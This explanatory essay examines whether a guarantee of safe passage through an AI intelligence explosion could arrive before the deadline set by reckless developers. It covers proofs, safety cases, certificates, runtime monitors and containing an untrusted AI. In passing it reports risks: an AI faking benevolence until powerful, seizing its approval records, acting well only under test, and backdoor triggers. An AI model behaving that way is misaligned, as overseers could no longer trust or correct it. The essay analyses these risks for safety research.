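# Whether Safe Passage Through a Technological Singularity Can Be Guaranteed in Time, and Whether Trying Beats Other Work

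## What a guarantee of safe passage would be, and when it would be in time

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve technology, including themselves, so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events by ordinary means. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) observed that a machine good enough at design can design a better one, and that the "explosion" that follows could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) named this process the intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI quickly leads to systems far beyond human ability. The word "singularity" spread later through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction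 writer Vernor Vinge, which described a point where "our models must be discarded". The essay also quoted Good's claim that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Whether an intelligence explosion would happen depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last. In simplified form, the argument in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, assumes that intelligence can be measured, that people can build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the intelligence of what the machine can design. The gains then compound, and at 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence levels off about 21% above its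 starting point. Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument, but that an explosion was more likely to fail to happen because people or machines chose not to continue.

Safe passage means getting through the singularity without human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The purpose of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was to work out how to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good. Some researchers want a guarantee of safe passage rather than just good odds.

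### Proof, and what proof rests on

A guarantee is a statement that harm cannot happen, or that its probability is at most some stated figure, provided that a list of assumptions holds. It comes with an argument that other people can check. Ben Goertzel, who builds general-purpose AI systems, argued in a 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that mathematics applies to the physical world only through assumptions. "Provably safe" AI might therefore mean AI whose safety follows from mathematics together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. Goertzel suggested that this party could be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Singularity Institute itself, but these two plainly would not accept the same assumptions.

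*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, gives a small example of how much the assumptions matter even when the proof is flawless. Suppose a proof shows that an AI system will keep to its rules for *n* steps, according to a mathematical model of its surroundings, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. The proof then supports a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ that the system keeps to its rules in the real world. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that comes to 37%. The true probability may be higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but the proof does not show that it is. Keeping the figure at 99% over a million steps would require a model that is wrong at most about once in a hundred million steps.

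Guarantees also differ in what they promise when their assumptions hold. The strongest kind is a proof that harm cannot happen. A microwave oven comes close to having one. Current reaches the part that heats the food only through a switch in the door, so an open oven cannot heat anything unless someone has bridged the switch or its contacts have stuck together.

Next in strength is a proved upper bound on the probability of harm. A thief who finds a bank card and gets three guesses at its four-digit PIN will succeed at most three times in ten thousand, if the bank drew the number at random. (A customer who changes it to a birthday has left the theorem behind.)

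A result that holds only in the limit of ideal training is much weaker. It shows that a system approaches acceptable behaviour as its training data or computing power grows without end, but not how close the system is at any given point. Similarly, a proof that a learner driver who practises for ever will eventually stop making mistakes would not help a pedestrian who meets the learner in the second week.

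The weakest kind of guarantee is a safety case, a structured argument, based on several kinds of evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the safety case for a passenger lift includes calculations of cable strength, a brake test, some years of inspection records, and the reasons for concluding from this evidence that the lift is fit to carry eight people.

Any numbers in a safety case rest on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though the usual 95% upper bound would be about three per million. These figures hold only while road conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Calculations about backup parts also depend on assumptions. Two sensors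 that each miss a pedestrian once in a thousand times will both miss one only once in a million times if their failures are independent, but thick fog can blind both at once.

The paper has a finer scale for the checking procedure, from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests. At level 6 the procedure would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and level 8 adds a formula for how much a finite run has left uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability is zero is a special case. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for a person to read and check. The paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong, although its formal definition of guaranteed safe AI, the family of designs it proposes, also admits results that hold in the limit.

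None of this ranks guarantees by how much people should trust them. A proof that rests on a doubtful assumption can leave more risk than a modest safety case whose assumptions people have checked for decades.

### A safe part, a safe machine and a safe world

A guarantee also covers a particular thing, and it is easy to mistake a proof about one part of a system for a proof about the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among their near-term goals. Suppose an engineer proves that the screening program inside such a machine rejects every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. The proof covers only the program, so someone who replaces the chip it runs on can still make the machine produce those sequences. Attackers have already exploited the physical properties of hardware to break into formally verified systems, which are systems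 that engineers have proved, with machine-checked mathematics, to meet a precise description.

Suppose that a second proof covers the entire machine, including its chip, its casing and its response to tampering. That is a guarantee about a system. If another manufacturer sells a synthesiser with no screening, anyone who wants the pathogen can use that one to make it, even though every theorem about the first machine remains true.

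A guarantee can sometimes cover a whole system without covering each part separately. Engineers can define precisely what it means for a self-driving car to drive safely, even though they cannot define correct behaviour for the software that recognises objects in its camera images. So for advanced AI, it may be easier to specify what the whole system must never do than what each network inside it should compute.

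Safe passage, though, is an outcome for the whole world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that solving the technical problem is "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented". A full guarantee would have to assume that nobody builds a dangerous system it doesn't cover. A proof about a program cannot establish that, because it depends on what companies and governments do. Researchers can hope to prove that a given system is safe, but safe passage also depends on who uses the system and when.

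### The deadline

The deadline is the moment after which a guarantee would no longer change the outcome, because dangerous systems built without it already exist. A guarantee is in time if it is finished and developers have adopted it before then. For example, a theorem published a week before the deadline is too late if rebuilding AI systems around it takes a year.

The deadline is the date when the first developer unwilling to wait for a guarantee can build a dangerous system. Suppose three companies could each build one, the first in four years, the second in six and the third in seven, and only the first two will wait for a guarantee. The deadline is then seven years away, and if the guarantee arrives in year eight, the two leaders' waiting will not have helped. If the second company decides not to wait, the deadline moves up to year six. If the third steals the leader's design, the deadline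 may fall in year four or five. A reckless developer that cannot build the system does not affect the deadline, and a capable one that waits affects it only by being a source of ideas and people for the others.

Vinge thought governments could not delay the singularity, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that laws against it merely ensure that someone else gets there first. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent AI of human level or above, the consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. This evidence is thin, since it is only one essayist's judgment and one seminar discussion. The reasoning also applies only to bans that some capable developer escapes; a ban that bound every capable developer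 would delay the singularity.

How sudden the deadline is depends on the explosion itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares three cases by a number *k*, the return on each unit of improvement that goes back into making further improvements:

- With *k* below one, improvement fizzles out and life goes on much as before, so that an intelligence explosion imposes no deadline (though people may still misuse the AI they have).
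- With *k* slightly above one, growth speeds up across the whole economy, on a timescale that leaves people some chance to react. A guarantee that came late might still do some good.
- With *k* far above one, the first system to pass the threshold could leave everyone behind before a second attempt at safety was possible.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was slow only because some neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a *k* of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. As Yudkowsky says, uranium is not intelligent. The reactor is not evidence about AI, but it shows that a process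 that looks manageable can be very close to one that is not.

### Four conditions

Work on guarantees is the best use of a researcher's time or a funder's money only if four things are all true:

1. A guarantee strong enough to matter is possible.
2. It is ready before the deadline.
3. The people who build advanced AI use it.
4. The same effort would not do more good elsewhere.

The list of conditions leaves out the need for a guarantee because the conditions concern whether working on one would help. Goertzel attributes to the Singularity Institute the view that advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. A person could accept that view and still think such a design is impossible or a century away. The conditions are also hard to meet together. If someone gives the first condition even odds, and the second and third even odds when those before them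 hold, the chance of all three holding is one in eight, before considering alternatives.

Goertzel denies that the first condition can be met. He argues that "friendliness" is too vague a goal to put into mathematics, and that high intelligence with realistic computing resources probably requires some basic unpredictability. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the difficulties serious but open to research.

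Timing divides many people who want to halt AI development from those who would keep working on proofs. The first group can accept that a guarantee is possible and still expect it to arrive too late on the present course, so they see the useful work as whatever postpones the deadline.

Even some people sympathetic to the project doubt the third condition. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Chalmers feared that financial, intellectual or military rivalry would push builders to ignore safety constraints. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that any costly safety measure tempts developers to cut corners, but offer two replies. The first is that much of the cost of a guarantee comes once, in describing acceptable behaviour and developing the methods of proof,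 after which checking each new system should be far cheaper. The second is that rivals who do not trust one another can still check the same proof, much as states accepted nuclear treaties partly because each could verify what the other was doing. The first reply addresses only cost, so if Vinge is right that a safe machine would be less able, developers would still be tempted to cut corners.

Two groups deny the fourth condition. One would rather test and correct real systems. Goertzel, who also belongs to this group, proposes building early machines such as robot helpers and artificial toddlers, studying their ethics by experiment, and using the results to decide what to do next. On this view, waiting also does harm, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure. Good went further and opened the 1966 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent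 machine early. The other group would develop a different technology first, such as tools that strengthen human minds.

Even Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate proofs, recommend a portfolio that also includes inexpensive testing, because nobody knows when dangerous levels of capability will arrive and some protection has to be ready whenever they do. They expect early partial results, such as tamper-proof sensors and remote kill switches, to be worth having even if the most ambitious designs never work. For example, a lock proven to open only with the right key is useful whether or not all four conditions hold.

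## The case that only a guarantee is good enough

Around 2010, some people close to the Singularity Institute held that anyone who built advanced AI without a proof of its safety would probably kill everyone. Ben Goertzel met this view in the comments on a blog post about OpenCog, his open-source project to build general-purpose AI. Several commenters hoped that OpenCog would fail, and one compared continuing without certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. In the essay that IEET published, Goertzel recalls that the Institute itself had helped pay for OpenCog's start in 2008, and that the arrangement gave him the title "Director of Research" there.

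Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, agreed that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. Since Goertzel could find no written argument for the stronger claim, the essay assembles one from conversations and online posts. It has four premises:

- Very few of all possible minds would be friendly to people.
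- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon lose all respect for the real ones.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, a sudden takeoff (an intelligence explosion too fast for people to stop) is fairly likely.
- A sudden takeoff from a design without a proof of friendliness will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted the premises.

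### The four premises

Goertzel found the claim about possible minds fairly plausible, but wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, and with it some reluctance to crush other beings. When readers of the forum LessWrong discussed Goertzel's essay, some supported this hope with an economic argument. They said an AI that destroyed humanity would lose the gains from trading with it, and even a partner who is worse at everything can be worth trading with. Others replied that this principle, known as comparative advantage, shows only that trading with a neighbour is better than ignoring the neighbour. Suppose an AI can buy ten units of electricity a day from a town. It gains from the trade, but it would gain more by covering the town with solar panels if that produced a thousand units a day. The Institute's position paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic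 Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), also traced the danger to indifference rather than malice, since people need resources for which an AI may have other uses.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, argued about an imaginary AI whose goal is to turn every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, thought that such a machine would keep its goal however intelligent it became, because giving it up would mean fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel suspected that a real mind couldn't run on explicit goals alone, because pursuing them takes too much computation, and that its goals would therefore drift away from silly ones. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Drift would be poor protection anyway, since it could also carry an AI away from good goals.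 A better objection to the premise is that developers don't pick minds at random but aim for friendly ones, so the danger depends on how badly they miss.

Goertzel doubted that a near miss would be so bad, because human values already take many forms and have survived centuries of change. But people made those changes, and they had human brains and much the same needs as their parents. That history is little evidence of what a machine would do with an incomplete copy of human values. If the copy left out freedom, for example, the machine might keep everyone healthy and comfortable in locked rooms. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought human values were too complicated for people to see by looking inward, and suggested that an AI might learn them by watching people and asking questions. This could solve the problem of complexity, but an AI could know what people value without pursuing it. Dalrymple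 and colleagues point out that an AI trained to earn human approval might do best by seizing control of whatever records the approval.

Goertzel expected AI to advance fairly gradually, and thought a sudden leap very unlikely until some AI had plainly matched a highly intelligent person. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave reasons to expect a leap after that point. By the time someone writes the necessary software, there may be enough hardware to run many fast copies of it. Human intelligence is also probably nowhere near the maximum, since people may be the least intelligent species that could have built a civilisation. Both views could be right, since progress could be slow up to that point and fast after it. Slow progress would give people time to study weaker systems, but that helps only if those systems behave as their successors will. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might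 pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to drop the pretence.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about unproven designs. The other premises suggest that an AI with the wrong goals would be disastrous, but careful engineers might get the goals right without being able to prove it. Goertzel had no strong sense of how a takeoff would go if it began from a design that seemed friendly but lacked a proof, and he expected experiments on early systems to show which features mattered. If someone puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at 50%, and the chance that an unproven design then ends in disaster at 50%, the risk from this route is 25%, which is terrifying but falls short of "highly likely".

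Two years later, in the dialogue, Goertzel complained that a member of the Institute's staff had promised a rigorous argument and never produced it. Muehlhauser answered, "I have the same complaint", and regretted that nobody had written up even the basic case for an intelligence explosion until Chalmers did. He offered a newer Institute paper, which argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. Goertzel mostly agreed with it but pointed out that it did not defend the Scary Idea.

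### What the Institute hoped to prove

The Institute's best argument for the premise about unproven designs concerned self-modification. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that an AI improving itself might need to make a million successive changes to its own code without a single catastrophe. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of corrupting the AI's goals, they would have only a 37% chance of surviving all million. A friendly AI would want to avoid such accidents, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, but it would have to recognise which changes were dangerous.

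Proof could stop these risks from piling up. In a 2005 message quoted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky observed that if the underlying axioms are consistent, a ten-thousand-step proof is as reliable as a ten-step one. If an AI makes only changes that it has proved harmless, and there is a 1% chance that its axioms or its definition of "harmless" are faulty, the risk from those faults stays at 1% however many changes it makes. But each change gives the chip a new chance to make an error, so the argument also relies on chips being almost perfectly deterministic, as Yudkowsky and colleagues believed they were.

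Even then, the Institute hoped for strong guarantees only about what an AI is trying to do. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that guarantees about the final outcome were out of reach. An engineer inspecting Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could tell that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, but not that it would win.

By 2013 the Institute had become MIRI, and its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". Muehlhauser's 2013 post used cryptography to explain why. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break a certain encryption system could also efficiently factor large numbers, which mathematicians assumed, but had not proved, to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking its user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen.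 Attackers have broken other systems by measuring how much power a computer uses, which security proofs usually leave out. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 one team published a "provably secure" digital signature with a mistake in its four-page proof, and in 2009 another team showed how to break the signature.

MIRI concluded that proofs can add confidence but never certainty, and that friendliness would be harder to specify than security because it involves so much philosophy. It still insisted on proof in the post: "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work." In a footnote, it allowed that the proof might cover only the top layer of control. The examples from cryptography are good evidence that proof is not enough, but they are no evidence that unproven systems always fail, which is what "definitely" implies.

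### An opponent cleverer than its overseers

The Institute worried mainly about accidents inside a well-meaning machine, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, worry about deliberate attacks by a very capable AI or a malicious person using one. Such an attacker could fake evidence, change people's beliefs, and bribe or blackmail the staff of a weapons site. But no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, much as people can confirm a finished sudoku they could never have solved. A 300-line program can check proofs in Metamath, a language that can express almost all of mathematics. People can therefore use proofs to hold a more capable opponent to a rule.

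Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if no proof of a system's safety exists, there must be some way to make the system unsafe, which a powerful enough AI may find. Their argument relies on a computer having a finite number of states and on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. The argument is sound for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but a proof can exist without anyone having found it. A memory of 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even if a machine were safe in all of them, the shortest proof could be too long for anyone to write down.

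Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the world's infrastructure might in theory be provably safe even if nobody had written out the proofs, but reply that people would then have to decide whether to trust it using evidence that an enemy could manipulate. This is the most persuasive part of their case, and it does not depend on Gödel's work. But proof would not fully protect people from manipulation. Under their plan, people would decide with help from AI what requirements the system must meet, and an AI that cannot fake a proof might still persuade them to prove the wrong thing.

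Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same standard to other safety methods. AI companies train their models on human ratings to discourage bad behaviour, but a theoretical result that the paper cites implies that clever prompts can still bring out any behaviour that training has made rarer but not eliminated. They write that anyone who proposes an alternative to proof must explain in detail how it guarantees success, though someone who thinks that no method can guarantee success will not accept this demand.

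### What tests cannot show

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that regulators already hold aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices to very strict safety standards. They argue that AI may soon be at least as dangerous, so it should meet standards at least as strict, and above some level of risk or capability its developers should have to demonstrate that it does. The comparison supports requiring quantitative evidence of safety better than it supports requiring proof, because an aircraft maker gives its regulator something closer to a safety case than to a proof that a crash is impossible.

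Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that tests alone could produce such numbers for advanced AI. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If the trigger is a random string of twenty letters, trying every possible string at a billion per second would take more than 600 billion years. Random tests would correctly show that failures are extremely rare, but anyone who knew the string could cause one at will. An AI that could tell a test from real use could also behave well only in the test.

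This limit on testing is a main reason three researchers founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They are Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs (a way to prove a statement without revealing why it is true), the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start RESI. They think tests are crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important classes of failure are absent. They want to follow the example of cryptography, where practitioners patched each cipher as attackers broke it, until researchers defined security precisely and invented systems that met the definition under explicit assumptions. But cryptographers could choose simple mathematical objects to build on, whereas training gives today's AI models an internal structure that nobody chose.

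The history of bridges offers a similar lesson. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, Dalrymple and colleagues report, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers could learn from the collapsed bridges. If the first collapse had killed everyone, they would have needed the theory beforehand, with much less evidence to build it from.

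RESI also argues for starting now, because developers are still settling the basic design of advanced AI, and adding safety will be much harder once medicine, finance and defence depend on these systems. That is a good reason to start early, but it does not show that starting now leaves enough time. On whether its approach is fast enough, RESI says, "It has to be." As grounds for optimism, it adds that fields such as cryptography have moved quickly once the right people took up the right questions, that AI tools can speed up the work, and that partial results can improve current systems along the way.

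### Does a final failure call for a guarantee?

If failure would be final, nobody could learn from it, so the first attempt has to work. That is a reason to make failure very unlikely, but whether to insist on a guarantee depends on the alternatives. For example, a healthy person should refuse an operation that kills one patient in ten, but someone who will otherwise die within the month should probably accept it.

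Suppose that advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe without a guarantee and 2% with one. If every developer can wait for the guarantee, they should, unless the delay itself does more harm. Now suppose that some developers will not wait, and that the guarantee has only a 10% chance of being ready in time. Working on it then lowers the overall risk to 18.2%. If the same effort spent on other safety work would lower the risk to 15%, the other work is better. The guarantee would need about a 28% chance of arriving in time to do equally well. This comparison holds even though failure is final, because a percentage point of extinction risk matters just as much whether a theorem or a test removes it.

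The calculation comes out very differently if MIRI was right that an unproven system definitely won't work. Suppose the risk without a guarantee is 99%, and other safety work could lower it only to 98%. Pursuing the guarantee is then the better bet if it has even a 1.1% chance of arriving in time. So the case that only a guarantee is good enough depends mostly on whether failure is almost certain without one, and Goertzel could never get a written argument for that claim.

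Even certain failure would not make a guarantee possible, or make anyone wait for it. What a person who fears a final failure should do depends on both:

| | Every developer will wait | Some developer will not wait |
|---|---|---|
| **A guarantee is possible** | Wait for it | Work on it if its chance of arriving in time is high enough |
| **No guarantee is possible** | Do not build dangerous systems, or build them only once the risk is low enough to accept | Lower the risk by whatever other means work best |

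Goertzel doubted that proof was feasible and was sure that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress. The Institute largely agreed on the second point. Muehlhauser listed it among his points of agreement with Goertzel, and Yudkowsky and colleagues expected a restrictive treaty to be hard to enforce because AI offers benefits and an advantage over competitors. By its own account, then, the Institute needed a proof that might not exist, and it could not count on anyone to delay AI until the proof was found.

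Tegmark and Omohundro propose to make developers wait by using powerful chips that only run programs carrying a proof that they meet agreed safety standards. A reckless developer would then have no hardware to run a dangerous system on. Today's chips don't require such proofs, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that malicious people can run openly available models on whatever hardware they can get. The new chips would therefore have to replace most of the powerful ones already in use, in every country that has them, before the deadline.

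## How a guarantee would be constructed

A proof that an AI system is safe needs a description of what the system can affect and a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a design called guaranteed safe AI, which has three separate parts. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification describes acceptable behaviour, and the verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model.

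### The three parts

The formal definition starts with the AI's policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on everything the AI has observed and done so far.

The world model takes in a state of the world and an action, and gives the probabilities of what happens next and of what the AI will observe. If designers cannot justify one set of probabilities, the world model can give a range, and the verifier then has to cover every case in it. For example, the world model for a self-driving car might assume that pedestrians step into the road between 0% and 5% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because a model that predicted people precisely would itself amount to a human-level AI.

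Proofs about harm need a world model because harm depends on outcomes. Without one, an engineer could prove that a medical AI never recommends more than 50 milligrams of a drug, but not that 50 milligrams is safe for the patient.

The specification takes the policy and the world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the car never hits anyone. Because this number has a maximum, a system that fully satisfies its specification can't score higher by doing more. The reward scores that developers use to train AI don't always have a maximum.

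The verifier takes the same two inputs, calculates or estimates the specification's value, and gives a range that should contain that value. If society has decided to accept a risk of one in 100,000, the system passes when the whole range lies above 0.99999.

The definition adds a condition for each part. The specification should reflect society's decisions about acceptable risk, ideally made after public deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee. The world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact. The requirements for the world model are very demanding, and critics doubt that anyone could meet them for a general-purpose AI.

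Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety each kind would bring if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | None; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None |
| **1** | A trained simulator that nobody can see inside | A panel of people judges the system by intuition |
| **2** | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, which people test against known scientific models | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets |
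| **3** | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| **4** | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts in the physical world |
| **5** | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes in parts, all of which people audit |
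| **6** | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, which take great effort to write |
| **7** | | Everything that people might want, in every context |

A system can use different levels for different parts. Its designers might prove that a sensor works in every possible world but use a much weaker model of the people around it. The verifier is rated separately, on the scale from 0 to 10 described earlier.

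### A worked example

Suppose a machine develops faults and repairs them. Its fault count starts at 0, and at each step it rises by 1 with probability 0.2 or falls by 1 with probability 0.8. These probabilities are the world model. The count can go below 0, as if the machine had built up a stock of spare parts. A count of 10 is a disaster, so the specification is that the count never reaches 10.

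Simulation is a poor way to check this. A million simulated runs would contain about one disaster on average, and no run could last long enough to show what happens over unlimited time. A verifier can instead use a certificate, which here is a danger score for each count *x*:

V(*x*) = 4^(*x* − 10)

The score is 1 at disaster and falls by a factor of 4 for each fault short of that, so at the start, ten faults short, it is 4⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. At each step, the count rises by one with probability 0.2, which multiplies the score by 4, or falls by one with probability 0.8, which divides it by 4. The expected score stays constant, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × ¼ = 1.

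This is enough to bound the risk. If we stop every run when it reaches 10 or after a million steps, whichever comes first, the average score at stopping is still 4⁻¹⁰. The score is never negative, and it is 1 in every run that reached 10, so the proportion of runs that reached 10 is at most 4⁻¹⁰. The same argument works for any number of steps, so the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most about one in a million.

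The general theorem behind this argument is Ville's inequality, which also applies if the average score falls over time. Mathematicians call a score of this kind a supermartingale certificate. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, discuss a casino that lends money to gamblers and then makes them play with a biased coin while they are in debt. A gambler's chance of ever getting out of debt is the ratio of the chance of winning a toss to the chance of losing it, raised to the power of the number of dollars owed. With a 20% chance of winning each toss, someone who owes ten dollars would get out of debt with probability 4⁻¹⁰. The fault count follows the same mathematics, so the bound in this example is exact.

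A certificate replaces a question about every possible future with a check on a single step, which matters most for large systems. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that calculating the exact probability of safety usually takes too much computation, whereas a certificate gives a bound without the full calculation. But the check is easy only once someone has found a suitable danger score. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme of that name, Ammann proposes using AI to find the score for systems that contain neural networks. For example, one neural network might control a power grid while a second supplies the danger score, and a small trusted program would check that the score meets the required conditions.

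Such a search could fail because no certificate exists. Abate and Ichtchenko rule this out for a wide class of safety properties, provided that the system's possible states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any such system and property, there are certificates that prove bounds as close as anyone likes to the probability that the system satisfies the property, though the theorem does not make these certificates easy to find.

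### A valid proof about the wrong world

Suppose the true chance of a rise is 0.4, perhaps because the machine works in a dustier place than its designers expected. The average score after one step is then 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × ¼ = 1.75 times the previous score, so the old certificate no longer works. A correct one uses 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 in place of 4 and gives a risk of 1.5⁻¹⁰, or about 1.7%, which is about 18,000 times the figure in the proof. The proof gave the wrong figure because its world model was wrong, even though every line was valid. If the true chance of a rise were 0.5, the count would be certain to reach 10 eventually.

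A mistake in the specification can do similar damage. If disaster actually occurs at a count of 6, the risk is 4⁻⁶, or 1 in 4,096, even with the original probabilities.

Designers who are unsure of the chance of a rise can assume a range of values instead of a single one. A wider range makes the guarantee more believable but weaker. If they are sure only that the chance never exceeds 0.3, they can replace 4 with 0.7 ÷ 0.3, and the bound becomes about 1 in 4,800, even if the chance varies from step to step within that limit. If they can rule out only chances above 0.4, the bound is 1.7%, and if the chance might be 0.5, they can prove nothing useful.

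However carefully designers choose the range, the truth may lie outside it. Harm can happen in two ways: either the assumptions hold and the system fails anyway, or the assumptions are false. This gives a general bound:

total risk ≤ proved risk + probability that the assumptions fail

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the world model of the fault count is wrong. The total risk is then at most 5.0001%, and may be much lower. If the only way the model could be wrong is that the chance of a rise is actually 0.4, the total is about 0.09%, which is still around 900 times the proved figure. A better theorem would hardly reduce the total, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the assumptions.

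The same problem affects any calculation of a very small risk. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examined assessments of whether particle physics experiments could cause a catastrophe, argues that the probability a risk assessment gives for a hazard holds only if its main argument is correct. When an assessment puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is likely to be far larger than that.

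Engineers can test some assumptions while a system is running. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bets imaginary money against the world model. A simple version for the fault count starts with £1 and multiplies its money by 1.8 whenever the count rises and by 0.8 whenever it falls. If the chance of a rise really is 0.2, the bets are fair (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1). By Ville's inequality, the monitor then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, so it can raise an alarm there with little risk of a false one. If the chance of a rise is 0.4, the money typically grows by about 11% a step and reaches £100 after about 45 steps.

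In this example, the alarm always comes before the disaster. Eight more rises than falls are enough to bring the money above £100, so the monitor raises the alarm by the time the count first reaches 8. This works only because the count moves one step at a time. If a power cut could take the count from 3 to 10 at once, there would be no warning.

An alarm is also useless unless a person or system can respond to it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. They therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state when its surroundings stop matching the world model.

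### An untrusted AI in a container

Guaranteed safe AI does not depend on how developers built the AI, or on whether anyone understands it. One version of the design makes no attempt to prove that the AI itself is safe. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, explained this version in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview. Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a well-engineered vessel. The process would have four steps:

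1. People write a specification for something they want, such as a piece of software, in the language of the world model.
2. The AI, inside a secure container, searches for a design and for a proof that the design meets the specification.
3. A small program that people trust checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the design leaves the container and the AI stays inside.

Even if the AI is dishonest and far more intelligent than its overseers, it cannot produce a valid proof that a bad design meets the specification. The resulting design could include neural networks, as long as each is small and does only one job, so that people can check what it does. Dalrymple also imagines factories that make protective equipment for a pandemic. The proof would show that the robots in such a factory can make only masks, so nobody would have to worry about them making drones.

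The world model in this scheme is a set of scientific statements used to prove things, and it does not have to simulate the future. It could not forecast the weather fifteen years ahead, but it might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. Dalrymple expects the proofs to be too complicated for people to follow, but the scientific assumptions behind them to be simple enough for experts to audit. The audit might take hundreds of thousands of scientists with help from AI. Neural networks could also contribute to the proofs, as long as someone can bound their errors. For example, the equations for a flowing liquid are very hard to solve, but it is easy to check how closely a proposed solution fits them.

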